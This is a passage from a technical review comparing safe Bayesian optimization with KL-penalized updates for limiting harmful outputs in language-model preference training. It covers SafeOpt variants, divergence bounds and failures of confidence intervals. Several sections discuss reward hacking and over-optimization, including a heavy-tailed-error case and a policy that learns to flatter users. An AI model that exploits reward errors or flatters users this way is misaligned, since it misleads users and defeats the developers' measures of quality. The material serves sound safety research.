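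The researchers tried the method on the Swiss Free Electron Laser, an X-ray source that operators must regularly retune. They adjusted between 5 and 40 parameters to increase the energy of the pulses. The safe version kept the pulse energy above a required minimum, and after 600 steps, or about 15 minutes, it had beaten the previous expert setting. The evidence for 40 parameters is a single successful run. The team also wanted to limit electron losses, but the monitoring system was unavailable.

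Searching along random lines would be almost useless in a language model. The slope along a random direction is typically $1/\sqrt d$ of the full gradient, so for an adapter with 3 million parameters it is about 1/1,700. *BOIDS* (2024) reports that even in ordinary optimization, LineBO is not competitive with recent high-dimensional methods, and suggests that random directions are part of the reason. Kirschner and colleagues themselves used estimated gradients to choose the lines for the laser.

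Particle swarms replace the grid with a group of moving points. These points search the certified region for uncertain settings that could expand it or turn out to be the best. The search still uses the Gaussian process's confidence intervals to decide what is safe, but it can miss settings that would expand the region and is not guaranteed to explore the whole reachable set. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) adds that the swarm needs tuning to work well. Kirschner and colleagues ran a swarm version on test functions with 6 and 10 parameters, where SafeLineBO clearly outperformed it.

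Swarms can be troublesome even in small problems. *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2020) used a swarm to tune two controller gains. Each trial required three swarm searches, and the method violated constraints when the researchers tuned the Gaussian process's settings. Fixing those settings reduced the violations but slowed the search. For the real machine, the researchers chose a different method with extra safety measures. A related algorithm in *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (2021) uses a swarm only to look beyond the certified region, and starts the swarm's points from a grid inside that region.

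LoS-GP-UCB, from *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, uses a simpler description of the safe set. After each trial, it marks a ball around the tested setting as safe. To get the radius, it subtracts the noise limit and the safety threshold from the measured value, then divides by the Lipschitz constant. After 1,000 trials there are about 1,000 balls, whether the space has 2 dimensions or 200. The algorithm runs a gradient search inside each ball for the setting with the highest upper bound, then tries the best one. Safety depends only on the Lipschitz constant and the noise limit, so a badly chosen kernel can waste trials but can't cause a safety violation.

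Unlike SafeOpt, the algorithm doesn't deliberately search for expanders, so it may never leave a good area to reach a better one. The paper recommends it for "moderately high-dimensional problems". *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), a later summary, still describes versions for high dimensions as ongoing work. The noise limit is also hard to apply to preference training, because the failure rate among 1,000 sampled responses is usually close to the true rate but could in principle be off by almost 1. A developer would have to use a confidence bound instead, which reintroduces a small risk of error with every trial.

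*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) presents ISE-BO, an algorithm that measures the safe setting $x$ that would give the most information about whether some uncertified setting $z$ is safe. It needs neither a grid nor a Lipschitz constant. It also accounts for differences in noise between settings, which SafeOpt ignores when choosing trials. This could help with a language model, since a failure rate near 50% is much noisier to measure than one near 1%.

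ISE-BO keeps the high-probability safety guarantee, but the proof that it eventually certifies every reachable setting applies only when the set of settings is finite. It searches for $x$ and $z$ together, so the inner search has twice as many dimensions as the original problem. For their tests with four and six parameters, Bottero and colleagues therefore restricted the search to random lines, as in LineBO. In these tests, where one half of the space was noisier than the other, ISE-BO needed fewer trials than SafeOpt-style exploration.

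### What ordinary Bayesian optimization can already do

Without safety constraints, the number of parameters is less of an obstacle than it used to be. *BO-Arena* (2026) describes how research moved from problems with fewer than 20 parameters to some with more than 1,000. Perhaps the simplest remedy is to increase the lengthscale, the distance over which values stay similar under the Gaussian process, as the number of dimensions grows. With a fixed lengthscale of 0.5, two random points in a unit cube have a covariance of about 0.07 in 8 dimensions and practically zero in 1,000, where a trial provides almost no information about the rest of the space. If the lengthscale grows with the square root of the dimension, the covariance stays at about 0.72.

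Other methods simplify the model or the search. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan et al., 2025) matched the state of the art on problems with 60 to 6,000 parameters by using linear models, after transforming the space so that the search didn't run to its edges. *Enhancing Trust-Region Bayesian Optimization via Newton Methods* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) searched only small regions around promising points, on problems with 50 to 300 parameters.

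These successes don't transfer easily to safe search. A long lengthscale or a linear model assumes that the function changes slowly and predictably. If that is wrong, an ordinary search wastes some trials, but a safe search certifies unsafe settings. A linear model would miss sudden drops in refusals like those Peng and colleagues found when they moved chat models' weights. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that safe searches in practice most commonly use short lengthscales, and that many fix their lengthscales in advance. Short lengthscales are more cautious, but they also make a large space unmanageable.

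HdSafeBO, introduced in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024), comes closest to combining safety with thousands of parameters, but does so by weakening the safety guarantee. It first compresses the settings into fewer dimensions, for instance with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which existing data vary most. It then searches a box around the best safe setting found so far, expanding the box after a run of improvements and shrinking it after a run of failures.

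The algorithm admits a setting if

$$\mu_{t-1}(z)+\beta\,s_{t-1}(z)\ge 0$$

where $z$ is the compressed setting, $\mu_{t-1}$ and $s_{t-1}$ are the estimate and standard deviation of its safety value, and $\beta$ depends on the required probability of safety $\alpha$. For $\alpha=95\%$, $\beta$ is about −1.6, which makes this an ordinary lower confidence bound. For $\alpha=50\%$ it is zero. HdSafeBO normally uses a positive $\beta$, so it may try settings that are more likely unsafe than safe, and the guarantee permits this only because $\alpha$ is then below 50%. It also applies to each trial separately, so the chance of at least one violation grows during the run.

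Wei and colleagues ran a synthetic test with 1,000 parameters, of which only 40 combinations mattered, and compressed the space to 50 dimensions. SafeOpt couldn't expand from its starting points. HdSafeBO found the best settings, and 81% of its samples were safe, compared with 77% or 78% for other methods, most of which don't try to keep every trial safe. The improvement is small, and 19% unsafe trials would be far too many for a model that the public uses.

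The largest control problem was a simulated arm that had to turn a bottle upright and hold it. The controller had 3,575 parameters, 65 for each of 55 muscles. The researchers reduced this to 325 by grouping the muscles into 5 typical patterns of activity. HdSafeBO learned the task efficiently, but every other method they tried failed when searching all 3,575 parameters.

They also tuned spinal stimulation in a paralyzed patient over a month. Only 3 of 504 trials were unsafe, causing large leg movements but no pain or injury. This was much better than in the synthetic test, but this problem had 17 parameters, and clinicians had already restricted the range and supplied 132 starting configurations.

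The compression has to preserve distances, because the Gaussian process uses them to estimate how similarly two settings behave. A developer could compress a language model's weights by keeping only the main directions in which earlier training runs moved them. Distances within that small space would be exact, but they would still measure differences in weights instead of behavior, and the search could move in only a few directions.

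### The dimension-free term in ZO-LBPG

ZO-LBPG, the barrier method that Chen and colleagues tested on a language model, has no grid and no kernel, so neither kind of growth in the first table affects it. Its cost still depends on the number of parameters, through its gradient estimates. To come within about $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, it needs on the order of

$$\varepsilon^{-6}+d^3\varepsilon^{-5}\ \text{ trajectories}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon^{-8}+d^5\varepsilon^{-7}\ \text{ human judgments}$$

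where a trajectory is one sampled response or sequence of decisions. Chen and colleagues describe the leading terms as dimension-free. They are right in the mathematical sense, because for any fixed $d$ the first term in each sum eventually dominates as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. But for trajectories this happens only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/d^3$, and for judgments only when it is below $1/d^5$.

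With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and constants ignored, the terms are:

| Trained parameters | Trajectories, first term | Trajectories, second term | Judgments, first term | Judgments, second term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $10^6$ | $2.7\times10^6$ | $10^8$ | $2.4\times10^9$ |
| 8 | $10^6$ | $5.1\times10^7$ | $10^8$ | $3.3\times10^{11}$ |
| 3 million | $10^6$ | $2.7\times10^{24}$ | $10^8$ | $2.4\times10^{39}$ |

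The dimension already dominates at three parameters. The last row corresponds to the smallest standard low-rank adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model, for which the first trajectory term would dominate only at an accuracy of about $4\times10^{-20}$.

The powers of $d$ come from the factor $d/\mu$ in the gradient estimates, where $\mu$ is the size of each nudge to the policy. For the slope to be accurate, $\mu$ must be small, in proportion to $\varepsilon/d$. Even with shared random numbers, the variance of the estimate from one pair is then about $d^2/\mu$, or $d^3/\varepsilon$. Averaging this down to an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $d^3\varepsilon^{-3}$ pairs per update. Each pair also needs about $d^2\varepsilon^{-2}$ evaluators to limit the bias introduced by converting votes into utilities, and there are about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates. Multiplying the three gives about $d^5\varepsilon^{-7}$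 judgments.

The algorithm must estimate the margins to within about $\varepsilon^2$, but the gradients only to within about $\varepsilon$, so the first terms have the higher power of $1/\varepsilon$. It estimates the margins from the current policy's own responses, without any nudges, so those terms don't depend on $d$.

These are upper bounds, and real runs may need far less, but Chen and colleagues tested at most 18 parameters. The bounds suggest the method could quickly become impractical, even for adapters as small as those Morris and colleagues trained. Going from 8 parameters to 13 multiplies the second term in the bound on judgments by 11, and going to 196 multiplies it by almost 9 million.

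Numerical scores would make much of this work unnecessary. Ordinary policy-gradient training calculates how each weight affects the probability of a response, so it doesn't have to find the gradient by trying random directions. Ni and Kamgarpour's barrier method, which uses such scores, has no $d^3$ term. In preference training, the scores would have to come from a reward model and a cost model, so the guarantee would depend on those models being right.

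### Letting training choose the direction

The practical alternative is to train all the weights as usual and use the safe search only to decide how much of the result to accept. The search then tunes one setting, such as the fraction moved toward the candidate, the KL coefficient or the cap on the likelihood ratio. A grid of 100 values is enough for this, and SafeOpt's bound on the information gain is useful again. This resembles LineBO but with a much better line, because training followed the gradient of the reward through all the weights.

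The developer can test a new cap with the labels on old responses, but a new fraction needs new responses and a new KL coefficient needs another training run. Certifying every step in the fraction moved takes many labels. Suppose the ceiling on the failure rate is 2%, the true rate stays at 1% along the path to the candidate, and the total variation distances between successive policies add up to 0.3. The developer labels 5,000 responses at each stop and assumes only one thing about harm, that the failure rate can't change by more than the total variation distance. If the whole search may fail with probability 5%, the labels at each stop certify a margin of about 0.0047 below the ceiling, so reaching the candidate takes about 65 stops and 325,000 labels.

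At ten seconds per label, that is about 900 hours of work. The eight-parameter run of ZO-LBPG would take 437,000 hours, and a held-out test of the finished candidate would take only 11. The extra 889 hours over the held-out test ensure that no one is ever shown a response from an uncertified policy. A Gaussian process could reduce the number of stops by sharing labels along the path, if the developer trusts its kernel.

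In this approach, training sets the direction of the move, and the safe search chooses only how far to go. Suppose the current policy has a margin of 0.10, and moving all the way to the candidate would raise helpfulness by 1.0 but lower the margin by 0.40, both at a constant rate. The search must stop less than a quarter of the way there, with a helpfulness gain of less than 0.25. Another candidate, trained with a stronger penalty for harm, might have gained 0.80 and lowered the margin by only 0.05, but the search can't find it because it isn't on the line between the current policy and the first candidate. Capping the likelihood ratio is somewhat more selective than moving a fraction of the way, but it also can't produce an improvement that the candidate lacks.

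Adding a second or third direction recovers some of this freedom while keeping the number of combinations manageable. Suppose the developer also has a safety-tuned checkpoint, and moving fully toward it raises the margin by 0.30 and lowers helpfulness by 0.20. If the effects add up, moving fully toward the checkpoint and nine-tenths of the way toward the first candidate leaves a margin of 0.04 and a gain of 0.70, almost three times the gain possible along the single line. The search could move toward the checkpoint first, raising the margin to 0.40 and allowing longer steps toward the candidate. With ten values for each fraction, two directions give 100 combinations and three give 1,000, which is about as many as is practical for a grid.

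## Comparison with KL-regularized updates

A KL penalty needs no grid, no safety labels and no certified starting policy, and it works on billions of weights at once. It keeps a new policy near the reference policy without measuring whether either is safe. A developer can limit harm by limiting KL divergence, but the KL limit required is far smaller than the divergence that preference training usually reaches.

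### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the penalized objective can be rearranged as

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star)$$

$$\text{with}\qquad \pi^\star(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$$

Only the last term on the right of the first line depends on $\pi$. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies agree, so $\pi^\star$ is the optimum. For any other policy, the objective is lower by exactly $\beta$ times that policy's divergence from $\pi^\star$.

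The optimum multiplies the odds between two responses by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is their difference in reward. With $\beta=0.1$, a difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a difference of 1 multiplies them by about 22,000. Harm affects the result only if it affects the reward, so a dangerous answer whose reward is mistakenly high gains as much as a good answer with the same reward.

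### Fixed and reset references

In repeated training, the developer has to decide whether the reference policy stays the same or moves to the latest policy after each round. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, write the second kind of update as

$$\pi^{k+1}\propto\pi^k\exp(r^k/\beta)$$

where $r^k$ is the reward in round $k$. If the reward stays the same, $T$ rounds multiply the starting policy by $\exp(r/\beta)$ a total of $T$ times:

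$$\pi^{T}\propto\pi^0\exp\left(\frac{T\,r}{\beta}\right)=\pi^0\exp\left(\frac{r}{\beta/T}\right)$$

If every round uses the same reward and penalizes KL divergence from the previous round's model, the optimal model after $T$ rounds with coefficient $\beta$ is the same as after one round with coefficient $\beta/T$. After five rounds, a coefficient of 0.1 therefore has the effect of 0.02.

Suppose the starting policy gives a dangerous answer 0.1% of the time, and the reward model scores that answer 0.1 above all others. With $\beta=0.1$, its probability after each round is:

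| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 0.10% | 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| Reset reference | 0.10% | 0.27% | 0.73% | 1.97% | 5.2% | 12.9% |

Someone who checked only the distance moved in each round could easily miss how far the policy moves overall. No single round moves it by more than 0.045 nats, and the five distances add up to 0.07 nats. The distance from the first policy to the last is 0.51 nats, about seven times that sum, which is possible because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

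In practice the reward model changes between rounds, so the exponent contains the sum of the rewards. Errors in different directions partly cancel, but a persistent bias, such as annotators' slight preference for agreement, builds up in full. A developer who wants to reset the reference can limit the total by raising $\beta$ as training goes on. If the coefficient starts at 0.1 and doubles every round, the effective coefficient never drops below 0.05, but the later rounds change the model very little.

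A fixed reference also limits good changes. A better answer that started at 0.1% with the same reward advantage would stop at 0.27% too. Wolf and colleagues found a similar trade-off. In their experiments, restarting each round from the supervised fine-tuned model was the most robust choice, though they note that it limits how far training can go. When each round continued from the last policy, the distance from the original model kept growing. These runs over-optimized again in the second round and didn't recover. Their average true reward, as scored by the large model that stood in for annotators, stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Starting each round partway between the last round's starting point and its result led to steady improvement but didn't match the restarts.

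A fixed safety threshold does not limit how far the model moves, either in total or in one round. With a ceiling of 2% on dangerous answers, a safe search could accept the first two rounds in the table and perhaps part of the third. If the answer becoming more common were harmless, the search could accept all five rounds. The search would need labels to tell the two cases apart, whereas the KL calculation gives the same result for both.

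### From a KL limit to a safety limit

Pinsker's inequality connects KL divergence to total variation distance:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

For costs between 0 and 1, the expected cost can't rise by more than the total variation distance. If the reference policy has a certified margin $m$, the new policy therefore still satisfies the constraint as long as

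$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le 2m^2$$

The rule also works with a divergence averaged over prompts, since the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average. A margin of 0.05 allows a divergence of up to 0.005 nats, and a margin of 0.02 allows up to 0.0008. The right-hand side of Pinsker's inequality reaches 1 at 2 nats, so the bound gives no information about safety at or above that divergence.

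Knowing the reference policy's failure rate gives a tighter limit. Sorting responses into failures and non-failures can't increase the divergence between two policies, so a reference failure rate $p_0$ and a new failure rate $p$ must satisfy

$$p\log\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

For a reference policy that fails 1% of the time, the two bounds allow these failure rates:

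| KL divergence | Highest failure rate, Pinsker | Highest failure rate, tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 nats | 6% | 2.1% |
| 0.05 nats | 17% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 nats | 51% | 22% |
| 2 nats | 100% | 58% |
| 5 nats | 100% | 100% |

With the tighter bound, a margin of 0.05 allows about 0.059 nats instead of 0.005. This bound cannot be improved using only these two numbers, because a policy that raises the probability of every failure by the same factor reaches the limit exactly.

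The expected cost of the exact optimum changes by at most $R/4$ per unit of $1/\beta$, where $R$ is the range of the rewards, so a KL coefficient $\beta$ of at least $R/(4m)$ keeps any increase within the margin $m$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.05, the coefficient must be at least 5, or 25 if the developer resets the reference over five rounds. But the same argument shows that the average reward can't rise by more than 0.05 either, so a coefficient large enough to rule out new harm without any safety measurements also prevents most of the benefit of training.

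### The distances that training covers

Wolf and colleagues compared policies at distances of 50 to 200 nats from the supervised fine-tuned model. Even 50 nats is 10,000 times the Pinsker limit for a margin of 0.05. Their penalty was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.0001 that subtracts only 0.01 from the objective at 100 nats. Other training runs may therefore stay much closer to the fine-tuned model.

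Some reports give the divergence per token, which is much smaller than the divergence of a whole response. The whole-response divergence is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, with the preceding text drawn from the new policy (*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, 2026). An average of 0.01 nats per token therefore comes to 4 nats over 400 tokens. Keeping a response of that length within 0.005 nats would limit each token to an average of 0.0000125 nats.

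A large KL divergence from the base model doesn't show that a policy is unsafe. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a policy that behaves like the base model 99% of the time and otherwise writes one extremely unlikely string. Its KL divergence is 13.35 nats, but its total variation distance is at most 0.01, so its failure rate can be at most one percentage point higher than the base model's. Total variation is therefore the better measure for certifying that a training step is safe.

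### What happens when the reward is wrong

The classic evidence on how far a policy can safely follow a learned reward is a 2022 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the study found that optimizing against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the score from a stronger, "gold-standard" reward model, an effect called over-optimization. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) likewise links smaller KL penalties to more reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward.

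Wolf and colleagues show that the KL distance at which the true reward starts to fall can change between rounds of preference training. They used a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 or 160 million, and collected preferences on 1,000 instructions per round. In the first round, the true reward fell sharply beyond about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the supervised model kept a positive true reward at similar distances, because the reward model had been trained on more relevant comparisons. A KL limit chosen in one round may therefore be too strict or too loose in another. Even in the later rounds, the gap between the distributions of learned and true rewards grew again at high KL.

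Kwa and colleagues show that a small divergence may not be enough to make a flawed reward harmless. They treat the learned reward as true utility plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of a huge value falls more slowly than any exponential. In that case, some policies reach an arbitrarily high learned reward at almost zero divergence, with no more true utility than the base model.

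For example, suppose the chance that a response's error exceeds $t$ is $1/t^2$. Errors above 10,000 occur once in 100 million responses. Raising their probability to 0.1% adds at least 10 to the average reward and moves the policy by only about 0.01 nats. Raising the probability of errors above one million to 0.001% gives the same gain and moves the policy by about 0.00015 nats. With a light tail, where the chance falls as $e^{-t}$, raising the probability of errors above 10,000 to 0.1% would move the policy by about 10 nats.

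This doesn't contradict the Pinsker bound. The policy in the example changes only 0.1% of its responses, so for costs between 0 and 1 it can do little additional harm on average. The developer would still see a large rise in reward even though the policy had not improved. And if some failures are so severe that no fixed cost range covers them, changing even 0.1% of responses could matter.

Weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit when the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and neither true utility nor the learned reward is too irregular. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. Scores from Starling 7B-alpha on 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, as did scores from a smaller model on 30,000 random sequences. Starling's scores on random text were harder to classify. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences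 that Starling overrated, but the best ones were so improbable that the 13.35-nat policy above gained only about 0.026 in reward.

That is reassuring for these two models, though they are small and date from before mid-2024. Kwa and colleagues think that real errors probably aren't independent of utility, and that future rewards may have heavier tails. Their theorem shows that bad policies with a small divergence exist, but not that training would find them. A bounded reward prevents this particular problem.

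### Chi-squared penalties

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so it adds little for a response that was almost impossible before. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]-1$$

Suppose one policy raises a common answer's probability from 50% to 90%, and another raises a rare answer's from one in a million to 1%. The first policy has the larger KL divergence from the reference policy (0.37 versus 0.08), but the second has the larger chi-squared divergence (about 100 versus 0.64). Chi-squared divergence better matches how much the developer knows about each policy, because comparisons drawn from the reference policy would almost never include the rare answer.

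Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use this idea in χPO, which changes one line of DPO. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, DPO sets the reward equal to $\beta\log z$, where $z$ is the likelihood ratio. χPO replaces this with $\beta(z+\log z)$, up to a term of the same kind. At the optimum, the ratio grows roughly in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. With $\beta=0.1$, a very rare answer whose reward is 1 above the rest becomes about 9 times as likely, compared with about 22,000 times under KL regularization.

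The χPO theorem concerns training on a fixed set of comparisons. The amount of data χPO needs to match a given policy depends on how well the comparisons cover that policy, measured by the policy's average likelihood ratio. For less conservative methods, including DPO, the amount can depend on the worst-covered policy that training might produce. Given enough data, χPO also can't end up much worse than the reference policy in true reward. The result assumes the Bradley-Terry model and applies only to reward, so preferred but harmful answers can still become more common.

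A limit on chi-squared divergence also limits the failure rate. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the failure rate rises by at most $\sqrt{D_{\chi^2}\,p_0(1-p_0)}$, where $p_0$ is the reference policy's failure rate. If $p_0$ is 1%, the policy that moved a common answer from 50% to 90% fails at most 9% of the time under this bound and at most 18% under the tighter KL bound. Both figures are worst cases, and a few thousand labeled responses would narrow the range much further.

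Li and colleagues use chi-squared divergence differently, in a method that trains a model to imitate expert answers by contrasting them with its own. The chi-squared term keeps the implicit reward within fixed limits, which makes training more stable, and the method outperformed earlier self-play methods in their experiments. In the general scheme, however, each update is still a KL-penalized step from the latest policy, so steps in the same direction can add up.

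### Where KL penalties do well

The KL penalty takes little computation. According to *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025), developers can estimate it more precisely from the full next-token probabilities with negligible extra computation, because training already produces these probabilities for the policy. However, reinforcement learning has to keep several models available at once, including the reference policy and the reward model. Safe search would also have to collect new safety labels.

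KL-penalized training also works at a scale that safe Bayesian optimization hasn't approached. In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) cite an early Claude model with 52 billion parameters and DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion. Both improved substantially with tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps. By comparison, ZO-LBPG used more than 500,000 simulated judgments for each update of eight parameters.

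KL-regularized updates also have strong theoretical support, because the penalty makes regret grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds instead of its square root. Regret here is the total shortfall in the penalized objective over all rounds. Without a penalty, the shortfall in a round is typically proportional to the error in the estimated reward, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt t$. With a penalty, the shortfall is $\beta$ times the divergence from the optimum, which for small errors is proportional to the squared error and so shrinks as $1/t$. Over 10,000 rounds, the $1/\sqrt t$ terms add up to about 200 and the $1/t$ terms to about 10.

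Zhao and colleagues proved a logarithmic bound for numerical rewards, using an algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertain responses. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed that preference learning does not need this bonus. In each round, its algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, re-estimates the preferences and moves to the optimal policy for the new estimate. This works because, for rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy's likelihood ratio to the reference policy always lies between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$. Every response the reference policy can produce therefore keeps some probability, so the algorithm continues to collect some data about all of them. In simulations it did about as well as more complicated methods.

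The constants depend heavily on $\beta$. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, removed a factor called the eluder dimension, which measures how often new data can surprise the learner and can be very large for flexible models. For numerical rewards, their bound is

$$O\left(\frac{e^{2/\beta}}{\beta}\,\log T\,\log\frac{N T}{\delta}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of reward functions under consideration and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The first factor is about 7 for $\beta=1$, but nearly 5 billion for $\beta=0.1$. Wang and colleagues conclude that greedy sampling has the better guarantee under strong penalties, and that an exploration bonus gives a sharper one as the penalty weakens.

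These bounds assume that the true reward or preference function is among the candidates, that prompts come from a fixed distribution and that the reference policy doesn't change. They also measure success by the reward, so if annotators reliably prefer flattery, the policy with zero regret flatters users, and the bounds describe how quickly training reaches that policy. SafeOpt's theorem instead prioritizes keeping every trial within a separate constraint, even if the search finds only a modest improvement.

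### Tests against conservative optimization

Prinster and colleagues argue that a KL coefficient, like other settings that limit how far a policy moves, does not correspond to a fixed level of risk. A user who wants at most 3% failures has to try several coefficients and measure the failure rate each one produces. This requires running the new policies, some of which may be unsafe. The likelihood-ratio cap that Prinster and colleagues propose lets the user set the tolerated failure rate directly.

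A test of this argument used an artificial problem with two parameters and an unknown feasible region. The safe policy sampled mostly within that region but away from the best point. The baseline was constrained Bayesian optimization, which modeled the objective with a Gaussian process and used a classifier to predict which points were feasible. Both methods ran at three sampling temperatures, with a target of at most 40% violations.

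Violations stayed well below 40% at every temperature with the cap, but were much higher and exceeded the target without it. Lowering the temperature seemed to reduce early violations slightly, but the user could not calculate which temperature would meet the target. The capped version reached a similar or slightly better objective value, possibly because it wasted fewer trials on infeasible points.

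The result supports the argument about indirect settings, but it doesn't compare safe Bayesian optimization with a KL penalty. The baseline had no KL penalty, and unlike SafeOpt it didn't require a high-confidence certificate before each trial. The test involved no language model. SafeOpt itself appears never to have been run on a language model's weights, so we don't know how it would perform there relative to a KL penalty. A fair experiment would start both methods from the same policy and give them the same number of labels, some of which the KL method could use to choose $\beta$. It would also have to count violations at every coefficient tried, including those the developer rejected.

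### Using both

The two approaches limit different things:

| Method | What it limits | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, fixed reference | Distance from one policy, traded against reward | The reward model is accurate near the reference | Low regret in penalized reward under the conditions above; safety only within a very small distance of a safe reference | Keeping a reference model available |
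| KL penalty, reset reference | Distance moved in each round | The reward model is accurate near the latest policy | No useful limit on total movement, since the effective coefficient falls to $\beta/T$ | The same |
| Chi-squared penalty (χPO) | Movement toward responses that the data barely cover | Bradley-Terry preferences and comparisons from the reference policy | Data needs that depend on coverage of the target policy; no separate safety constraint | About the same as DPO |
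| SafeOpt | Violations of a measured constraint | A safe seed set, a valid smoothness limit and a known noise level | Every trial is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$ | Safety labels during the search, and only a few parameters |

One way to combine them is to put both into the training objective. Wei and colleagues, who adapted DPO to training with a cost limit, maximize reward minus a KL penalty while requiring an expected cost of at most zero. For a given price $\lambda$ per unit of cost, the optimum is

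$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\left(\frac{r(y)-\lambda\,c(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the dangerous answer with a reward advantage of 0.1 has a cost of 0.5 and the others have none, then with $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$ its odds fall by a factor of 55. Without the cost term, they would rise by a factor of 2.7. The KL term still penalizes moving toward responses absent from the reward and cost models' training data. But the formula relies on the cost model, so the developer still has to check the resulting policy.

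A developer can then use a safe search to decide how weak the KL penalty may become. The search would vary $1/\beta$, which is zero at the reference policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, a certified margin of 0.05 allows an increase of 0.2 in $1/\beta$, so the first step goes from the reference policy to $\beta=5$. The search would have to stop there without new safety measurements. If fresh labels at each stop again certify a margin of 0.05, it can continue to $\beta=2.5$ and reach $\beta=0.1$ after 50 steps. At 5,000 labels per stop, this would take about 250,000 labels. These step lengths apply only to exact optima. For policies from real training runs, the developer would have to estimate the total variation distance between each new policy and the last certified one before showing anyone the new policy's responses.

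In repeated training, the reference policy for the KL penalty can change between rounds while the safety threshold stays fixed. The developer trains a candidate with a penalty toward the policy that supplied the latest comparisons, because the reward model is most reliable near that policy. A safe search then moves toward the candidate as far as the labels allow, and the accepted policy becomes the next reference. In the example with the 2% ceiling, the developer would stop in the third round at the latest, even though the KL divergence in that round was only 0.007 nats. They could then raise $\lambda$ and train another candidate from the last accepted policy.

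## How the guarantees fail and how to check them

When an assumption behind a safe search is false, the search keeps certifying settings as safe, with no warning or visible change in its output. Developers have to look for the failure themselves, but most failures leave traces in the predictions, the labels or the record of past tests.

### Confidence intervals that are too narrow

SafeOpt's theorem requires intervals that contain the true function at every setting and after every trial. Researchers have usually set the intervals' width by multiplying the standard deviation by a constant instead. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* lists implementations that used 2, 3 or 4, and reports no known implementation that used the width the theory requires. Fixed constants were still usual at the end of 2025, according to *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*.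 An interval of two standard deviations on either side of the mean covers about 95% of the plausible values at a single setting, and only if the Gaussian process is right.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* tested this on 100 artificial functions with an RKHS norm of 10, generating 10,000 noisy data sets for each. With a constant of 2, the true function left the interval at one or more points in an average of 27% of data sets. This failure rate had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions, so the intervals almost always held for some functions and usually failed for others.

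The researchers also ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with a norm of 10. Where they computed the interval's width from a norm bound, they allowed a 1% chance of failure. The table includes LoSBO, a method explained below:

| | Constant width of 2 | Norm bound 2.5 (too low) | Norm bound 10 (correct) | Norm bound 20 (too high) | LoSBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation, average | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
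| Runs with a violation, worst function | 28.6% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that never got started | 1.9% | 3.2% | 30.4% | 68.3% | 0.02% |
| Final performance | 88.8% | 88.8% | 82.5% | 76.7% | 90.9% |

When the norm bound is set too low, the average violation rate of 0.86% looks acceptable, but one function had violations in 13.4% of runs. The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately. A developer has only one function to search and can't know whether it is one with a high violation rate.

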